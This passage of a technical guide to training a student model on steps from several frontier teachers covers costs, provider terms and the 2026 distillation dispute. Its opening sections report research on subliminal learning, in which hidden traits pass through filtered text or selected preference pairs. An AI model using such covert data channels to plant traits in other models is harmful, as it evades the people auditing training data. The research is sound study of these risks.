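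Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They ran thousands of experiments with small models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely produce this result in more than 5% of students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
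|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows compare versions of a model with 160 million parameters, and the last compares that model with one that has about a billion. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. When students trained on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but outside teachers don't supply those probabilities.

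Training on numbers from a frontier model is therefore unlikely to change another company's student much. Ordinary text is riskier. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed from one model family to another through answers to everyday instructions, even after a filter had removed every answer that mentioned its subject. Later work found subtle traces of the preference that people and judge models could often spot.

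Preference pairs can carry a trait even if the teacher writes none of the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from an existing set of pairs and gave a teacher an instruction $s$, such as to answer in Spanish. They scored each pair by how much the instruction shifted the teacher towards the chosen response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

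If the teacher finds the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the pair's score is $w = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The original set contained no Spanish, yet a student trained on only the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish. Such effects also appeared in students from other model families. Each pair favors the trait only slightly, but the effect adds up over many pairs.

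Teachers that pick winning steps also shape which pairs the student sees, so they could pass on some of their preferences this way. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it would. Aden-Ali and colleagues searched for the pairs that best fit one trait, whereas a developer would keep pairs because a step looks correct. A trait that only one of three teachers has should also affect fewer pairs, though none of these experiments tests that.

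In Feng and colleagues' version of the experiment, a larger $\beta$ in DPO strengthened the transfer and a small one prevented it, so keeping the student close to its reference model isn't a safeguard. They also warn that direct questions can miss a trait. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal but mentioned the target animal in everyday stories. A developer should therefore test with both direct questions and story prompts, and compare the student with one trained on pairs that another teacher selected. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to put these effects into words.

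### What do unreliable labels do to DPO?

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, deliberately used small models as poor supervisors. In one setting, a 2B model wrote arithmetic solutions for a 7B student to imitate, and another model built from the same 2B base then chose one answer from each pair the student wrote. The other settings were the same arithmetic problems with a 7B supervisor and a 70B student, and two other tasks, database queries and safe instruction following.

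After SFT, the students did better than their supervisors. DPO on unreliable comparisons then improved the students little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. DPO did improve the same starting model when the comparisons were perfect, so the unreliable comparisons were the main cause of the poor results.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the student moves far from the reference model and learns the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevents this but keeps the student close to a reference model that has already learned mistakes from the supervisor's solutions. When the comparisons were unreliable, only a narrow range of $\beta$ values helped.

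Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the training data:

1. Fine-tune a student on the available solutions.
2. Let it write an alternative solution to each problem.
3. Ask the judge to compare the alternative with the stored solution.
4. Replace the stored solution if the alternative wins.
5. Fine-tune a new student on the updated data and repeat.

A wrong verdict now puts one poor solution into the dataset, which a later round can replace. The student can also change a lot between rounds, because nothing ties it to the previous round. This method beat DPO in all four settings with model supervisors, and also when people working under time pressure supervised a 70B student.

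These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose students learned well from pairs with many doubtful labels. But their pairs came from two models of clearly different quality, so on average the labels favored the better answer. Ye and colleagues' judges compared two answers from the same student, which often differ only slightly, and made systematic mistakes. Mistakes that several frontier teachers share are also systematic, so adding more pairs wouldn't average them out.

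For single steps, a developer could store the best known step for each prefix and compare the student's new proposals against it. This would discard the rejected steps, and no published work has tested it. It makes most sense when the teachers' verdicts are poor and outcomes can't be checked.

### Can several teachers train a stronger student?

A specialized student may eventually outperform its teachers. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MACPO*, studied this case with three teachers of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a 70B student, which they trained to be helpful and harmless. Each round works as follows:

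1. Every teacher answers each question.
2. The student computes the perplexity of each answer, which is low when it finds the text likely. The answer with the lowest perplexity becomes the chosen one.
3. A second version of the student, which has learned from examples of bad behavior, writes the rejected answer.
4. The student trains on the pair with DPO and an added SFT term.
5. The teachers train in the same way, with the student's answers as the chosen ones and answers from badly behaved versions of themselves as the rejected ones.

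Both the student and the teachers improved, according to a separate reward model and human judges. With more teachers, the student improved for more rounds and ended up better.

MACPO does not take a vote among the teachers or check which one is right. It relies on the student to assign low probability to bad answers, which may work for harmful or unhelpful replies that a large model already recognizes. In mathematics, it would accept any mistake to which the student assigns high probability, including mistakes the student shares with its teachers.

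Goel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that differences between teacher and student help. In 12 pairings of a small teacher with a larger student across 15 language tasks, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. Students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that their teacher got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. A weaker teacher can therefore teach a student things it doesn't know, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

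### Are teachers from different companies safer?

Using teachers from several companies probably gives better protection against biases that belong to one company. Self-preference, preference leakage and subliminal learning are all strongest when the models are the same or closely related. With teachers from three companies, the third can judge a dispute between the other two, and no single model's style decides every label.

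The case is much weaker for plain mistakes. He et al. found that models from different companies disagree more often, but that doesn't make their agreement reliable. The measured correlations imply that three teachers provide fewer than two independent votes, and the overlap seems to grow as models improve. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality. But on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one, and the gains came from models that failed on different questions.

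A developer should choose a second teacher that corrects steps the first gets wrong, as measured on a sample with known answers. A model from a different company is more likely to do this, but it can still fail on the same steps.

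## What do outside teachers cost, and how dependable is access to them?

Each additional teacher adds to the cost of every step, because it has to read the whole prefix before proposing the next step. A developer can estimate this cost fairly well in advance, but it is harder to predict whether a teacher will stay available and unchanged. Some providers don't allow their models to be used as teachers at all.

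### A budget for 10,000 trajectories

Suppose the task prompt has 300 tokens and the student's trajectory has 20 steps of 300 tokens each. A teacher reads 300 tokens before it proposes the first step and 6,000 before it proposes the last. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and $T$ steps of $L$ tokens, one teacher's total input is

$$TP + L\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2} = 6{,}000 + 57{,}000 = 63{,}000$$

Three teachers therefore read 189,000 tokens per trajectory and write 18,000. A trajectory of 40 steps would double the output but almost quadruple the input.

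Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists the same prices for OpenAI's top model. If the third teacher also costs this much, 10,000 trajectories would cost $22,320, with $15,120 for 1.89 billion input tokens and $7,200 for 180 million output tokens. Prices change quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same prices that OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists for GPT-6 Astra. The same calls would cost $27,900 at those rates.

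The $22,320 buys 600,000 proposed steps at 200,000 prefixes. If one prefix in 20 yields a usable preference pair, each of the 10,000 pairs costs $2.23. The published token counts for Critical Step Optimization leave out this cost. Choosing the winning step can add to it. If a judge compares two steps in both orders at a quarter of the prefixes, writing 100 tokens each time, the 100,000 calls add about $3,400.

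### Reasoning, caching and fewer steps

Frontier models usually reason before they answer, and providers normally bill the reasoning as output even when the customer can't read it. The developer can't always avoid this cost, because TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If each call uses 1,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 300-token step, the reasoning alone costs $24,000, more than everything else in the budget. Price per token is therefore a poor guide to the final bill. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models get better results with fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost of a step even at the same price.

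Caching lowers the input bill because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Each prefix in a trajectory begins with the entire previous one, so only 6,000 of a teacher's 63,000 input tokens per trajectory are new. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, which is 1.25 times the normal input price, and $0.20 per million to reuse it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, storing costs $10 per million and reuse costs $0.40. For 10,000 trajectories, caching reduces the input bill from $5,040 per teacher to $714 for Fable 5.2 and $828 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

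To get these savings, the developer has to send the calls for one trajectory in order and without long pauses. If all 20 calls start at once, none can reuse what another has stored, and if each call stores its whole prefix, input costs 25% more than with no caching. Providers also set a minimum length for cached text, but that affects only the first few prefixes, which are short and cheap.

Developers can also save by sending calls as a batch, which gives the provider more time to answer. Anthropic halves its input, output and cache prices for batches, and OpenAI also charges half. In principle, developers can combine batches with caching, but calls in a batch may run in any order, so they can't count on both savings in full.

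The table shows the approximate cost of 10,000 trajectories with three teachers. In the last two rows, the developer picks 5 of the 20 steps at random.

| Plan | No reasoning | 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, full price | $22,300 | $46,300 |
| Every step, batch price | $11,200 | $23,200 |
| Every step, with caching | $9,500 | $33,500 |
| Five steps, full price | $5,600 | $11,600 |
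| Five steps, with caching | $3,500 | $9,500 |

Caching cuts the cost by 57% when the teachers don't reason but only 28% when they do, because it doesn't reduce the cost of output. Asking the teachers at only a quarter of the steps cuts the cost without caching by three quarters whether or not they reason, so it is the more dependable saving. Asking each teacher three times at every step, to separate real disagreement from chance, raises the total with caching to about $25,000 without reasoning and $97,000 with it.

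Instead of choosing steps at random, the developer can ask one teacher at every step and consult the other two only where its proposal differs in effect from the student's step. If that happens at a fifth of the prefixes, the cost with caching and no reasoning falls from $9,500 to about $5,200. However, the other two teachers are then never consulted where the first teacher makes the same mistake as the student, and correcting those mistakes is one of the main reasons for having several teachers.

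Agents cost much more because each call has to process all the earlier tool output again. If a tool returned 2,000 tokens after every step, three teachers would cost about $114,000 at full price and $24,000 with caching, again without reasoning. Caching matters far more for long trajectories like these than for short mathematical solutions.

### Failed calls

Some calls to outside teachers fail to return a step, and budgets usually don't allow for this. In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim asked four frontier models to solve 150 hard programming problems and had trouble with three of them. At first, 52% of Grok's calls came back empty because of timeouts and other technical faults. Gemini's prepaid credit ran out, so its last 34 problems returned billing errors. The Claude run stopped after 122 problems.

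After Kim completed the missing runs and retried the empty calls, Gemini solved 77% of the problems, Claude and GPT 69% each, and Grok 50%. Assuming Gemini solved the problems affected by its 34 billing errors at its usual rate, counting those errors as wrong answers would have lowered its score to about 59% and moved it from first place to third.

Grok's score is still hard to interpret. Even after the retries, it returned no usable code for 41 problems. Of the 109 answers that contained code, 69% passed the tests, compared with 72% for Claude. Most of Grok's deficit may come from missing answers, although the problems it failed to answer could have been the hardest. Kim calls the comparison favorable to Grok, but counting every missing answer as a failure has the opposite effect. The models also ran through command-line tools, so Grok's failure rate isn't a good estimate of the rate over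 a direct connection.

A system that looks for disagreement has to count an empty reply as missing, not as a different step. If each of three teachers independently fails on 5% of calls, at least one proposal is missing at 14% of prefixes, or about 28,500 of the 200,000 in the budget. When only two replies are left, a vote can end in a tie.

The missing replies may not be a random sample either. A hard step usually takes more reasoning, so a teacher's reply is more likely to hit a time or length limit. If the developer drops every prefix that is missing a reply, the training data will contain too few of the hard steps where teachers disagree most. Retrying failed calls and comparing failure rates on easy and hard tasks would show how serious the bias is.

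### Changing versions

Anthropic has released three versions of Claude Fable in 2026, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. A project that collects steps over several months may therefore record steps from different models under one teacher's name. Versions can differ considerably, as with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic reports scores of 32.4% and 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0.

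A new version also makes old accuracy records unreliable. If a teacher improves from 80% to 90% accuracy and the developer keeps the old weight, a weighted vote will give it too little influence. The developer can reduce this problem by requesting a specific version and remeasuring accuracy after any change. A name such as "chat-latest", which appears on OpenAI's price list, does not specify a fixed version.

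A different model may answer a request sent to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards send many queries about cybersecurity and biology to weaker Opus models. Customers who connect their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. If they do, they may attribute steps to Fable that came from Opus. Most of these errors would be in those two subjects, so they would not average out. Access can also stop completely. Anthropic's page for Fable 5 includes one notice that the model was unavailable and another that the company had restored access.

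Small changes to the interface can also matter. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 changes how OpenAI's interface preserves earlier reasoning when a customer edits the beginning of a conversation. Developers make such edits when they replace one step and ask the teacher to continue. After the change, the same visible edited prefix could lead to a different next step.

The developer may therefore be unable to repeat the teacher calls months later, but can still repeat the training if they store every prompt and reply with the date, the settings and the name of the model that actually answered.

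### Hidden or summarized reasoning

Most frontier providers return the final answer and either a summary of the reasoning or none of it. In the price example, a teacher could use its hidden reasoning to work out that 20% of 120 is 24, then write only "The final price is 96." The step is right, but a student trained on it may learn to state a result without calculating it. For a harder problem, the visible step can depend on a long calculation that a small student couldn't do without writing it out.

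A summary is a poor substitute for the teacher's full reasoning because it may leave out the part that led to the step. In the experiment where GPT-5 mini condensed other models' reasoning, students trained on the condensed solutions could hardly solve anything. It would be better to ask the teacher for a short step that contains all the working a reader needs to check it.

Hidden reasoning also makes disagreements harder to explain. If two teachers propose different tool calls, one may have noticed a problem in a file that the other misread, but the calls alone don't show this. The developer can ask each teacher to justify its step afterwards, but the justification is new text and may not match the original reasoning. Branch rollouts avoid this difficulty because they compare only outcomes.

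### What do the providers' terms allow?

Some terms of use prohibit using a teacher model's outputs to build a competitor, while others restrict distillation regardless of the student's purpose. Kim summarized four companies' terms in July 2026.

| Provider | Restriction, according to Kim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers may not build competing products or train competing models |
| OpenAI | Customers may not develop models that compete with OpenAI |
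| Google | The Gemini terms also restrict competing uses |
| xAI, the maker of Grok | Customers may not distill the outputs, whether or not the student competes |

This is one researcher's reading of the terms, in a paper whose experiments depended on it. Providers can also change their terms at any time, so a developer should read the current contracts before collecting any data.

Whether a ban on competing models applies depends largely on what the student does. A model that sorts a company's invoices probably doesn't compete with Claude, but a general coding assistant probably does. Kim, who didn't release the teachers' outputs or any student trained on them, argues that academic research falls outside such bans if nobody sells the resulting model. That defense works less well under xAI's terms. Kim points out that the main result came from reinforcement learning on public problems, without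 the teachers' text, but the earlier experiments trained students on Grok's solutions.

A developer who uses Claude only to judge steps, and trains a process reward model on its verdicts, should assume that the same terms apply as for copying Claude's text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and lists this as part of the alleged distillation.

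A project with several teachers has to satisfy every provider's terms. One preference pair may contain a step from Claude, a step from Grok and a verdict from GPT. If the developer records where each part came from, it can remove one company's contribution from the dataset later, but would then have to retrain the student.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by leading AI companies. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines authorized distillation narrowly, as distillation within one company or under an open model's permissive license. Training a small, non-competing student on a commercial model's answers fits neither case, even where the provider's terms allow it.

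### The 2026 dispute over large-scale distillation

Both sides in this dispute accept distillation as a normal technique, but they disagree about what Chinese companies did and whether they had permission. On February 23, Anthropic accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

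Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Google published similar evidence at about the same time. These accounts come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a national security threat and as one way for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of computing power.

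The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this as an attempt to act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation.

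Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), published the day before the accusation, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited the model's performance to original changes in its architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of Moonshot, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the White House's claim.

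Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, also joked that building a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on July 1 and K3's would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot could have had about five weeks. That is very little time to train such a large model from scratch, but it may be enough to add another model's outputs late in training. The arguments from Xia and Huang don't rule this out, nor does Ball's concession, because distillation could have contributed to K3 without fully explaining it.

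On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory extending the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also repeat the allegation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3.

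Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have combined several campaigns, including some for later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights and a permissive license, so distilling it would count as authorized under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These problems make the advisory weak evidence about which models were distilled into which, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

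China's government rejected the advisory within a day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In July, the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and defended the practice as common in both countries.

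The comparison with American companies is only partly fair, because one side is accused of distilling without permission. Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026), but Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China at all.

On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, called such distillation "competition" (Qué!, 2026, *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación*).

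### What the dispute means for ordinary customers

The agencies' advisory is guidance and doesn't create new legal duties for customers, but the defenses it recommends could still affect them. Anthropic looks for high volumes of similar prompts that concentrate on a few abilities and produce text useful for training. A multi-teacher project fits that description even if the provider's terms allow it. The budget above includes 200,000 calls to each teacher, all with the same instructions, which is more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The obvious precaution is to ask the provider for written permission before starting.

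Worse answers from a teacher would be harder to notice than lost access. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Anthropic is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers. If a provider wrongly suspected a permitted project, the teacher's steps could get worse without any error message, and the developer might mistake the altered steps for real disagreement between teachers. Checking outcomes would catch steps that lead to wrong answers, but not correct steps that teach the student less.

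### Open-weight teachers

Many of these problems disappear if the developer downloads the teacher. The weights don't change and nobody can withdraw the copy, so the developer can repeat a call years later. The developer can also read the full reasoning and the token probabilities. The license determines what training is allowed, and some licenses permit it without conditions.

Such teachers are also cheap to use through a paid API. In July, Fortune reported prices of $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. At those prices, one teacher's 60 million output tokens, without reasoning, would cost $900 with Kimi K3, $264 with GLM-5.2 and $52 with DeepSeek V4, compared with $2,400 with Fable 5.2.

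The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, though a small student may not need the best teacher. If Kimi K3 was partly distilled from Claude, which is disputed, it may have picked up some of Claude's mistakes and habits. Using both as teachers would then provide less independent evidence than you would expect from models with different makers.
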